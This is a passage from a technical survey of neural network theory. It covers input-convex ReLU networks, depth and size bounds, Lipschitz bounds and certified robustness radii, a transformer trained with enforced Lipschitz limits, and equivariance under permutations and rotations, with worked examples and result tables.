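The smallest permitted $z$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and a larger $z$ only raises the result. The same holds in deep networks with non-negative weights, because a higher hidden value never lowers the output. If a hidden value had a negative weight in the output, minimizing the output would make that value as large as possible instead of setting it to the ReLU's value.

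Minimizing over the input as well makes $x$ another variable of the program. Amos and colleagues consider this impractical for their tasks and use approximate gradient-based methods instead. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) covers a current use of these networks, as stand-ins for other models in optimization problems.

### Feeding one input-convex network into another

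An input-convex network can decrease as an input increases, so the composition of two such networks may not be convex, as in the earlier example of $|x|$ followed by $-y$.

This matters in control, where a model predicts a system's next state from its current state and a control action, then uses that prediction as the current state for the next step. Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, require non-negative weights on the state but supply each action $u$ together with $-u$, which has the same effect as allowing weights of either sign on $u$. Predictions many steps ahead are then convex in the actions. But the model cannot represent a system in which a higher state now leads to a lower one later.

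They tested the approach on a simulation of a 12-storey office building, choosing heating and cooling settings to minimize predicted energy use over the next six hours:

| Model of the building | Prediction error | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.240 | 4.07% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 0.051 | 11.73% |
| Input-convex recurrent network | 0.054 | 23.25% |

The unrestricted network predicted energy use slightly better, but the settings found with it saved only half as much energy. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller savings to the search, which is not guaranteed to find the minimum of an unrestricted network.

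However, their guarantee has a gap because they also set lower limits on the states. The actions that keep a convex function above a limit need not form a convex region. For example, $|u|\ge1$ holds on two separate half-lines. Only upper limits are certain to keep the problem convex.

### Every convex piecewise linear function

Chen and colleagues prove that input-convex ReLU networks can compute every convex piecewise linear function. Such a function is the maximum of its affine pieces $L_1,\dots,L_K$. For three pieces, the network is

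$$\max(L_1,L_2,L_3)=L_3+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(L_2-L_3+\mathrm{ReLU}(L_1-L_2)\big).$$

If the pieces have the values 5, 2 and 4, the inner ReLU gives 3, the outer one gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2+3)=1$, and the result is $4+1=5$. The differences $L_1-L_2$ and $L_2-L_3$ may have negative coefficients, but these apply directly to the input. Every weight on a hidden value is 1. In general, the construction uses $K-1$ hidden layers with one unit each for $K$ pieces.

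The approximation result mentioned earlier follows, because maxima of affine functions can come arbitrarily close to any Lipschitz convex function on a closed, bounded region. Curved functions may need very many pieces, though. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound, which for half the squared length of $x$ on the unit cube with $d$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2^d\omega_d}\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{d/2}$$

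pieces, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted error and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. For ten inputs and an error of 0.001, this is about 380 billion.

Liu and colleagues conclude that input-convex ReLU networks use their parameters inefficiently, but many pieces do not always require many units. This function is the sum of ten functions $\tfrac12x_i^2$, and 24 ReLU units can approximate each of them to within 0.0001. A single hidden layer of 240 units therefore achieves the required error, with $25^{10}$ pieces. Chen and colleagues cite this kind of efficiency as a reason to train a network instead of fitting the affine pieces directly.

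Liu and colleagues represent curvature exactly by adding terms of the form $\|Ax+d\|$ and $\|Bx+e\|^2$ to the output, with non-negative weights. Each term is a convex function of an affine map, so the weighted sum stays convex.

### When negative weights offset each other

The earlier example from Gagneux and colleagues has two hidden layers of two units and is convex despite a negative weight. With $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, its second layer is

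$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b-1),\qquad q=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-0.5),$$

and its output is $p+q$. A piecewise linear function is convex if its slope never falls as one crosses a fold. The negative weight on $a$ could make the slope fall only where $a$ switches on, at $x_1=0$. The change in slope there depends on which second-layer units are on:

| $x_2$ | Units on | Change in slope as $x_1$ rises past 0 |
|---|---|---|
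| below 0.5 | none | 0 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | $q$ | $+2$ |
| above 1 | $p$ and $q$ | $-1+2=+1$ |

When $p$ is on, $b>1+a$, which makes $2a+b-0.5$ positive, so $q$ is on too. The weight of 2 in $q$ therefore always offsets the weight of $-1$ in $p$, and the slope never falls.

To prove that no input-convex network of this shape computes the function, Gagneux and colleagues examine the function's folds. The fold of a second-layer unit can bend only where it meets the fold of a first-layer unit, so the bends determine where the first-layer units must fold. Matching the remaining folds then requires either a negative weight between the hidden layers or a function that is not flat in a region where the original is 0. The function has six affine pieces, so the construction of Chen and colleagues gives an input-convex network of another shape that computes it, with five hidden layers of one unit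 each.

Such offsetting requires at least two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, each unit bends the function along a line, and a negative output weight makes the slope decrease across that line unless another unit on the same line offsets it. But a single unit plus an affine term can replace all the units that share a line. Gagneux and colleagues prove that an input-convex network can therefore compute any convex function computed by a network of the same width with one hidden layer and direct connections.

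### Depth

Bakaev and colleagues prove that an input-convex ReLU network needs exactly $n-1$ hidden layers to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers. For 1,000 numbers, it needs 999 layers, while an unrestricted network needs ten if it compares the numbers in pairs, as in a tournament, and only two with the construction described earlier.

The tournament fails because $\max(s,t)=t+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$ puts a weight of $-1$ on $t$. This is allowed in the first round, where $t is an input. In later rounds, both $s$ and $t$ are hidden values, which cannot have negative weights. An input-convex network can instead compare the maximum so far with one new input in each layer.

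The proof that fewer layers are not enough applies the simplex argument from the previous section to a simplex with $n$ corners. The direct connections now let a ReLU add any single point to a shape, not only the point 0, but the network still has to add the corners one at a time, each in a new layer. The first corner corresponds to an affine function, which needs no hidden layer, so the network needs at least $n-1$ hidden layers.

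The ReLU is the reason for this extra depth. *On Minimal Depth in Neural Networks* (Valerdi, 2024) studies a construction that corresponds to units that output the maximum of two hidden values. These units need no subtraction, so the tournament works, and the maximum of $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ layers, rounded up.

But even with such units, no fixed depth is enough for all convex piecewise linear functions of four or more inputs. A four-dimensional shape can have any number of corners with an edge between every two of them. If such a shape is a sum of other shapes, one of those has as many mutually connected corners. If it is the shape of the maximum of two functions, the shape of one of those functions has at least half as many. Each layer can therefore at most double the number of mutually connected corners, so a function whose shape has $k$ of them needs at least $\log_2k$ layers.

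In three dimensions, no shape has more than four mutually connected corners, so Bakaev and colleagues instead measure the largest connected group of triangles on the shape's surface. As they work backwards from the output, undoing a ReLU removes only one corner and the triangles that touch it, so breaking up a large group takes many layers. For every $k$, they obtain a convex function of three inputs that needs more than $k$ hidden layers in an input-convex ReLU network, though a constant times $k^2$ layers are enough.

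### Size

Some convex functions also require exponentially many units. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (Hertrich and Loho, 2024) gives the example of maximum weight matching. The inputs are weights on the edges of a graph, and the output is the largest total weight of a set of edges that share no vertices. This function is convex because it is a maximum of sums of inputs. Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1965.

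Hertrich and Loho show that any input-convex network for this function can be converted into a linear program for matching, with at most a constant times as many inequalities as the network has units. Thomas Rothvoß had proved that every such program needs exponentially many inequalities, so the network needs exponentially many units. The argument also covers networks that only approximate the function.

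The exponential lower bound on the size of input-convex networks for matching does not cover unrestricted networks, because they can subtract. Hertrich and Loho leave open whether unrestricted networks also need exponential size. They therefore suggest only cautiously that input-convex networks may not be the best way to enforce convexity.

### One subtraction restores every function

Every piecewise linear function is the difference of two convex ones, a result that Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich (2024), in *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions*, trace to papers from 1986 and 1987. It also follows from the formula of Wang and Sun given earlier, which writes any such function as a sum of maxima with signs. The maxima with positive signs add up to one convex function, and those with negative signs to the other. The function with two valleys from above, for example, is

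$$\big||x|-1\big|=2\max(|x|,1)-\big(|x|+1\big).$$

Every continuous piecewise linear function is the difference of two convex ones, and input-convex networks can compute both. Two such networks side by side, with one given a weight of $-1$ at the output, can therefore compute any continuous piecewise linear function and approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. *CDiNN* (2021) uses this design for networks that do not have to be convex.

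A function has infinitely many such decompositions, because adding the same convex function to both parts gives another. Brandenburg and colleagues report that no known finite procedure is guaranteed to find one with as few affine pieces as possible, and prove that a recent method for two inputs does not extend to more. The problem becomes finite if one fixes in advance where the slopes of the two parts may change. For a network with one hidden layer, the best decomposition is then unique.

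### Splitting a trained network to explain it

Zimmermann and Loho split trained ReLU networks into two parts that are both convex and monotone, and use the parts to show which pixels led to an image classifier's decision. The method carries every hidden vector as a difference $u-v$, starting with $u=x$ and $v=0$. It also writes each weight matrix as $W=A-B$, where neither $A$ nor $B$ has negative entries. It then computes

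$$r=Au+Bv,\qquad s=Bu+Av .$$

Their difference $r-s$ is $W(u-v)$, the value that the original layer passes to its ReLU. Because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r-s)=\max(r,s)-s,$$

the next layer receives $\max(r,s)$ as its $u$ and $s$ as its $v$. The positive and negative parts of any bias go to $r$ and $s$. All weights are now non-negative, and the maximum is convex and non-decreasing, so both parts stay convex and monotone. For instance, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ is neither convex nor non-decreasing, but the method turns it into

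$$\max(1,x)-\max(0,x).$$

The two parts cancel only at the end, so their values can become enormous in a deep network. Zimmermann and Loho limit these values by shifting both parts by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged. The parts' slopes also grow very large, so the method replaces them with a mixture of those slopes and the original network's.

To explain a decision, their method SplitCAM multiplies the values in a chosen layer by these adjusted slopes and adds up the results at each position in the image. One test checks whether the most strongly highlighted pixel lies on the object that the network should recognize:

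| Network | SplitCAM | Best existing method tested | Random highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.8% | 88.7% | 45.8% |
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 97.1% | 44.0% |

Another test removes the most strongly highlighted fifth of the pixels and measures how far the network's score for the class falls. On this test, existing methods did slightly better on VGG16 and clearly better on ResNet18.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from convexity and monotonicity. The VGG16 result in the table uses a shortcut in the pooling layers that preserves neither property. In a simpler version that highlights pixels by slope alone, the object was found in 89.8% of images with the original network's slopes and in 95.6% with a mixture of slopes. Without the adjustment towards the original network, the figure was 40.1%, lower than with random highlighting.

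## How do Lipschitz bounds grow with depth?

The Lipschitz constants of the layers in a chain multiply, as shown earlier, so small differences between layers matter a great deal in deep networks:

| Constant of each layer | Bound after 10 layers | Bound after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 13,800 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about $10^{30}$ |

A constant below 1 causes a different problem, because the output of a deep network then hardly depends on the input.

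### Sums and skip connections

Constants add when a network adds the outputs of two branches. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|f(x)+g(x)-f(y)-g(y)\|\le\|f(x)-f(y)\|+\|g(x)-g(y)\|\le(K_f+K_g)\|x-y\| .$$

A skip connection $x+f(x)$ around a block with Lipschitz constant $L$ has the Lipschitz bound $1+L$, and the block $f(x)=Lx$ attains it. A stack of a hundred skip blocks with $L=0.1$ therefore has the same bound as a stack of a hundred plain layers with constant 1.1.

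One way to avoid this growth is to replace the sum with a weighted average. In a network with $N$ blocks, each one computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,f(x),$$

which has a constant of at most $1+(L-1)/N$. For $L=1$ the bound stays at 1 at any depth. For $L=2$ and 100 blocks it is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use blocks that subtract a term instead:

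$$x-\tau W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2},$$

where $W^{\top}$ is the transpose of $W$, and $\|W\|$ is the most by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If $x$ and $W$ are single numbers, the slope is 1 when the ReLU is off and $1-\tau W^2$ when it is on. The condition on $\tau$ keeps the second slope between $-1$ and 1, so the block is 1-Lipschitz despite its skip connection. The same holds for matrices.

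### Using the same distance in every layer

The product rule applies only when the same distance is used for one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs. Suppose the first layer copies a number, turning $x$ into $(x,x)$, and the second turns $(a,b)$ into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. The first layer has constant 1 if the distance between its outputs is the largest change in any coordinate, and the second has constant 1 if the distance between its inputs is Euclidean. Together they compute $\sqrt2\,x$, which has constant $\sqrt2$, even though the product of the two constants is 1.

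In Euclidean distance, copying an input into two branches costs a factor of $\sqrt2$:

$$\|(x,x)-(y,y)\|=\sqrt{\|x-y\|^2+\|x-y\|^2}=\sqrt2\,\|x-y\| .$$

Adding two branches multiplies the bound by another $\sqrt2$, so copying and then adding has the bound 2, which is correct because the result is $2x$. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, copying leaves the bound unchanged and adding doubles it.

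A mismatch between norms can be much more serious in a wide layer. With $n$ coordinates, the Euclidean distance can be $\sqrt n$ times the largest change in any one coordinate, so for 10,000 units the computed bound could be 100 times too low.

### Why the product can be far too high

Even with matching distances, the product can be higher than the actual constant, as it was for the network that computes $|x_1-x_2|$, and the gap can grow with depth. The network

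$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

has one layer that copies $x$ with a change of sign and another that adds the results. Each has constant $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 2, although the constant of $|x|$ is 1. The product allows for both units responding to a change at once, but they are never on together. Because $||x||=|x|$, stacking 20 copies of this network still gives $|x|$, but the bound rises to $2^{20}$, or about a million.

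Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a shifted version of this example to motivate a tighter product in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*. For each layer, they take the largest constant of any group of units in which no two have exactly opposite inputs. This gives the correct value of 1 for any number of copies.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be a loose bound even when the layers are linear. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the bound is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only when the first layer's most-stretched output points in a direction that the next layer also stretches most.

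Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, describe two further causes. A unit may never switch on. For example,

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$$

has a bound of a million, but $z$ is always 0. The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to one of the two units in the network for $|x|$ raises its bound from 2 to about 1,000.

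Rescaling can also lower the bound. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scaling and reduced the product from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. A method that analyses the network as a whole found a bound of 17.9 but took almost five minutes. In other published comparisons they cite, the product was too high by factors of 100 to more than $10^{20}$.

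Kuang and colleagues nevertheless recommend limiting the product during training, because the network can then learn weights for which the product is tight. They replace ReLU with the pair $(\cos x,\sin x)$, which moves around a circle at speed 1 as $x$ changes, so there is no region where its output is constant. On classification tasks, this design had lower errors than several established ones at most of the limits they tested. The product can therefore be a practical constraint during training, even if it is very loose for networks trained without it.

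### Keeping every layer at constant 1

In Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest *singular value* of its weight matrix. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions. A bias doesn't change the constant, and ReLU has constant 1, so a chain of ReLU layers is 1-Lipschitz if none of its weight matrices has a singular value above 1.

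*Spectral normalisation* divides each matrix by its largest singular value. If a matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the normalised matrix leaves the first unchanged and divides the second by 4. Five such layers in a row divide the second coordinate by 1,024. The bound is still 1, but the network's output now barely changes with the second coordinate.

*Orthogonal* matrices avoid this loss because all their singular values are 1. They preserve the length of every vector, so it does not matter how directions align between successive layers. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses orthogonality constraints to make the product a meaningful bound for the whole network.

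Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, describe three ways to obtain orthogonal weights. A penalty during training pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but usually doesn't make them exactly orthogonal. A formula can instead turn any freely trained matrix $\theta$ into an orthogonal one, for example

$$W=\exp(\theta-\theta^{\top}).$$

For a $2\times2$ matrix, this is a rotation, and the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of $\theta$ determines the angle. The third approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimizer so that every training step keeps them orthogonal.

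### Estimates that are too low

Computing singular values exactly is slow, so spectral normalisation usually estimates the largest one with the *power method*. The method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^{\top}$, which turns it towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which $W$ stretches the current vector. $W$ stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate approaches that value from below.

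A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has Lipschitz constant 2. Power iteration starting from the vector $(1,10)$ gives successive estimates of 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98 for this constant. If the designer stops at 1.19 and divides the matrix by it, the resulting layer has constant 1.68. Ten such layers in a row can stretch the difference between two inputs about 180 times, although the designer believes that the network is 1-Lipschitz.

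A safe method has to approach the largest singular value from above. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never smaller than that value, and for the example it is $\sqrt5$, or 2.24. The largest singular value of $W^{\top}W$ is the square of the one for $W$, so we can apply the same formula to $W^{\top}W$ and take the square root, which gives 2.03. Repeating the step gives 2.001. Brau and colleagues recommend this approach, known as Gram iteration.

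They also describe how researchers exploited errors in the published code of GloRo, a certification method. The program certified its answers as robust for 98.42% of the images in a standard test set, although attacks within the stated distance succeeded on a larger share.

Rounding can also make a guarantee false even when the Lipschitz bound is correct. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives counterexamples to guarantees from a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. Rounding makes the network's values jump, so the floating-point program is not Lipschitz. Murray keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs.

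### What 1-Lipschitz ReLU layers cannot compute

Making every layer 1-Lipschitz excludes some functions that are themselves 1-Lipschitz. For example, to make both layers of the network for $|x|$ 1-Lipschitz, we would have to divide each weight matrix by $\sqrt2$, which turns the function into $\tfrac12|x|$.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that this problem has no solution with ReLU. If every weight matrix has a largest singular value of at most 1, and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards from the output, so every layer has to preserve its length. A ReLU unit that is off sets its part of the gradient to zero, so every unit that affects the output must be on. The network is then linear because none of these units switch on or off.

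Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with *GroupSort*, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, a network can compute $|x|$ in three steps:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(x,-x)\;\mapsto\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|x|,-|x|)\;\mapsto\;\tfrac12\big(|x|+|x|\big)=|x| .$$

The first and last steps are linear maps with constant 1, and the middle step sorts the pair with the larger value first.

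They also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region to within any chosen error.

1. For any two points $x$ and $y$, some affine 1-Lipschitz function agrees with $f$ at both.
2. Keep $x$ fixed and choose such a function for each of finitely many points $y$. If the points are close enough together, the minimum of these functions is nowhere above $f$ by more than the permitted error. At $x$ it still equals $f$.
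3. Do this for finitely many points $x$ and take the maximum of the resulting functions. This is also nowhere too far below $f$.

The proof requires networks that can compute the maximum and minimum of two other networks. A GroupSort network does this by running the two side by side and sorting their outputs. This requires copying the input, which increases distances unless distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate. The theorem therefore uses that distance to limit the later weight matrices, and Anil and colleagues left the purely Euclidean case open.

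### Approximation theorems from 2025 and 2026

Murari and colleagues show that ReLU is sufficient if the network has suitable skip connections. With $\tau=2$ and $W=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(-1,1)$, their block turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into

$$\big(x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\;x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\big)=\big(\max(x_1,x_2),\min(x_1,x_2)\big),$$

which is GroupSort for a group of two. From such blocks they build networks that compute every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function with one output exactly, and so approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. A width of $d+3$ is enough for $d$ inputs if the network also has suitably limited linear maps between the blocks. In Euclidean distance, some of these maps have constants above 1, although the whole network is always 1-Lipschitz.

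Shi and colleagues study plain ReLU networks with a fixed limit on their tighter product, which need not be 1. Standard constructions approximate $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with the tent map $T$, using

$$x^2\approx x-\frac{T_1(x)}{4}-\frac{T_2(x)}{4^2}-\dots-\frac{T_m(x)}{4^m},$$

where $T_i$ is a composition of $i$ copies of $T$. Its slopes of $2^i$ and $-2^i$ make the bound explode, even though $x^2$ has a slope of at most 2 on this interval. Shi and colleagues instead build the functions $T_i/2^i$, whose slopes are 1 and $-1$. With this and similar changes, they show that deeper networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy while the width and the bound stay fixed. For a function of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$ (roughly the number of derivatives it has), the error falls about as fast as $D^{-s/d}$, where $D$ is the depth.

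Kratsios proves that a neural network can approximate any convex, $L$-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded, convex region as closely as desired while itself being convex and $L$-Lipschitz. The network computes a maximum of affine functions whose slopes are at most $L$, and taking a maximum does not increase the Lipschitz constant.

### From a bound to a certified radius

A Lipschitz bound can guarantee that a small change to an input won't change a classifier's answer. The classifier scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score. The *margin* $M$ is the difference between the two highest scores.

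Suppose that the vector of scores has Lipschitz bound $L$ in Euclidean distance. The difference between two scores is the inner product of this vector with one that contains a 1, a $-1$ and otherwise zeros. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the difference has Lipschitz bound $\sqrt2L$. Moving the input by a distance $r$ can therefore reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt2Lr$, and the answer cannot change as long as

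$$r<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*. If the two highest scores are 4.0 and 2.6, the margin is 1.4. The certified radius is then about 0.99 with $L=1$ and about 0.001 with $L=1{,}000$.

The margin and the Lipschitz bound must be considered together, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the certified radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34. Designers therefore train 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss that also rewards large margins.

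The usual measure of success is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. It can underestimate robustness because the bound may be loose. Accuracy under attack can overestimate robustness because a stronger attack may exist. *LiST* (2026) points out that the true figure lies between the two.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies among recent 1-Lipschitz networks. Its network uses orthogonal weights and takes the absolute value of some hidden values, which preserves the length of the gradient. It combines information from neighbouring positions in an image by shifting some of the values by one position instead of using trained filters. The table compares it with BRONet, a leading 2025 design. Each pair of numbers gives the ordinary accuracy and then the certified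 accuracy.

| Data set | Radius | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 36/255 | 87.2%, 78.3% | 92.7%, 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 108/255 | 87.2%, 54.5% | 92.7%, 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 36/255 | 61.6%, 49.1% | 63.6%, 55.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 36/255 | 52.3%, 40.7% | 57.0%, 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1 | not reported | 41.0%, 22.4% |

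These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels in one number, or about 0.65 levels in every number at once.

Part of the improvement comes from size. The LipNeXt networks in the table have 512 million parameters for the CIFAR data sets and 2 billion for ImageNet, compared with fewer than 100 million for BRONet. When Hu and colleagues compared networks of similar size on CIFAR-10 without additional training images, certified accuracy at the smallest radius was 71.2% for LipNeXt and 70.6% for BRONet. LipNeXt also trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole system, as Brau and colleagues note.

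### A transformer with a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested whether a language model can work well with a small Lipschitz bound. They began with small networks. Two image classifiers with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When an attacker changed the images, accuracy fell more slowly for the classifier with the lower bound. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy.

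They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text, starting from a version of GPT-2 that volunteers had optimized for training speed. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound, so Newhouse and colleagues changed the scaling inside it and removed the steps that normalise hidden values. They replaced skip connections with the weighted averages described above, and after every training step they reduced any weight matrix whose constant exceeded a chosen limit.

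| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Original model, no limit | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model was correct about half as often as the original. To match the original, it needed a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. The limits on its weights made training stable without the usual normalisation, and the same modified transformer failed to train without them.

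The weighted averages keep the bound from growing with depth only if every block has Lipschitz constant 1. With a limit of 16, a block with two weight matrices can have a constant of more than 200. The bound for an attention block also increases with the size of its inputs, and their maximum size grows from layer to layer.

A bound of $10^{264}$ is correct but has no practical use. Even a margin of 100 would give a certified radius below $10^{-262}$. The bound also doesn't show that the model is unstable, because the actual constant may be far smaller.

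Small hidden values do not imply a small Lipschitz constant. The function $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, yet its slope reaches 1,000. Newhouse and colleagues measured hidden values on 393,000 tokens of text and take their small size as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. Estimating the model's sensitivity requires comparing its outputs for slightly different inputs, and even then the largest ratio of output change to input change is only a lower bound on the constant.

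The bound of 10 is a guarantee, but its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Newhouse and colleagues measure the size of a vector by its root mean square, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. A vector with 10,000 entries and a root mean square of 1 can have a single entry of 100, so one output score can change by much more than 10 times the input change. Replacing one input token with another is also not a small change. The vectors that represent tokens have a root mean square of at most 1, so two of them can be up to 2 apart, and the bound then allows the output to change by up to 20.

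The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy a network must lose to have a small Lipschitz constant. To reach a bound of 10, Newhouse and colleagues had to limit every weight matrix to a Lipschitz constant of 1, which also excludes networks whose actual constant is small but whose computed bound is large. The loss of accuracy may therefore come partly from the method of computing the bound.

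## When does equivariance survive, and how fast do small errors grow?

In symbols, equivariance of a map $f$ under a transformation $T$, with the prescribed output transformation $T'$, means that

$$f(Tx)=T'f(x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

This has to hold for every transformation in a chosen collection, such as all shifts or all rotations, each with its own $T'$. If every $T'$ leaves the output unchanged, $f$ is invariant.

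Suppose that the next layer $g$ satisfies $g(T'y)=T''g(y)$. Then

$$g(f(Tx))=g(T'f(x))=T''g(f(x)),$$

so the composition is equivariant too, and by induction so is a network of any depth.

If $g$ is equivariant only under transformations other than $T'$, the composition may not be equivariant. For example, swapping the inputs of $x_1-x_2$ changes the sign of the output, but ReLU is not equivariant under a sign change. The composition $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is 0 for both $(1,3)$ and $(5,6)$, while the swapped inputs give 2 and 1. The composition is therefore not equivariant under the swap, because no transformation of the output can map 0 to both 2 and 1.

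### Permutations and shifts

A linear layer with three inputs and three outputs has nine free weights. If it is equivariant under all permutations, it has only two. A permutation can move any position to any other, so the three weights that connect a position to itself must be equal. It can also move any pair of different positions to any other pair, so the remaining six weights must be equal. The three biases must also be equal.

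Here is a network with two such layers and a ReLU between them:

$$y_i=3x_i-(x_1+x_2+x_3),\qquad h_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i),\qquad z_i=h_i+(h_1+h_2+h_3).$$

| Step | Original input | First and third inputs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | $(1,2,4)$ | $(4,2,1)$ |
| First linear layer $y$ | $(-4,-1,5)$ | $(5,-1,-4)$ |
| ReLU $h$ | $(0,0,5)$ | $(5,0,0)$ |
| Second linear layer $z$ | $(5,5,10)$ | $(10,5,5)$ |

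Attention without position information is permutation-equivariant too.

A convolution uses the same weights at every position, which makes it equivariant under shifts. For example, on a ring of four positions, the convolution $y_i=x_i-x_{i-1}$ turns $(0,3,1,0)$ into $(0,3,-2,-1)$. Shifting the input by one position gives $(0,0,3,1)$, and the new output, $(-1,0,3,-2)$, is the earlier output shifted the same way.

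### Activations and rotations

ReLU applied to each coordinate commutes with permutations but not with rotations. For example, a 90-degree rotation takes $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_2,x_1)$. Rotating $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, and rotating that gives $(0,1)$.

If an invertible matrix $M$ commutes with ReLU, so that $\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx)=M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$, then $M$ permutes the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. When $x$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, $Mx$ is a column of $M$ and ReLU must leave it unchanged, so $M$ has no negative entries. If a row had two positive entries, $a$ and $b$, we could choose an input with 1 in the coordinate that multiplies $a$, $-t$ in the one that multiplies $b$, and zeros elsewhere. That row would then give $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-tb)$ on the left and $a$ on the right, which differ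 for every $t>0$. Each row therefore has only one nonzero entry. If $M$ also preserves lengths, it is a permutation.

This restriction is severe for rotations by arbitrary angles. As the angle grows from zero, the matrix that transforms the hidden vector changes gradually, but one permutation cannot change gradually into another. The hidden vector therefore has to stay the same under every rotation. If the input is a vector in the plane, the first layer's weights must then be zero, so the network computes a constant. Pacini, Dong and colleagues proved a general theorem in 2024 that also covers other activations applied to each coordinate separately.

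*Norm nonlinearities* avoid the problem by changing a vector's length but not its direction. One example is

$$v\mapsto \mathrm{ReLU}(\|v\|-1)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

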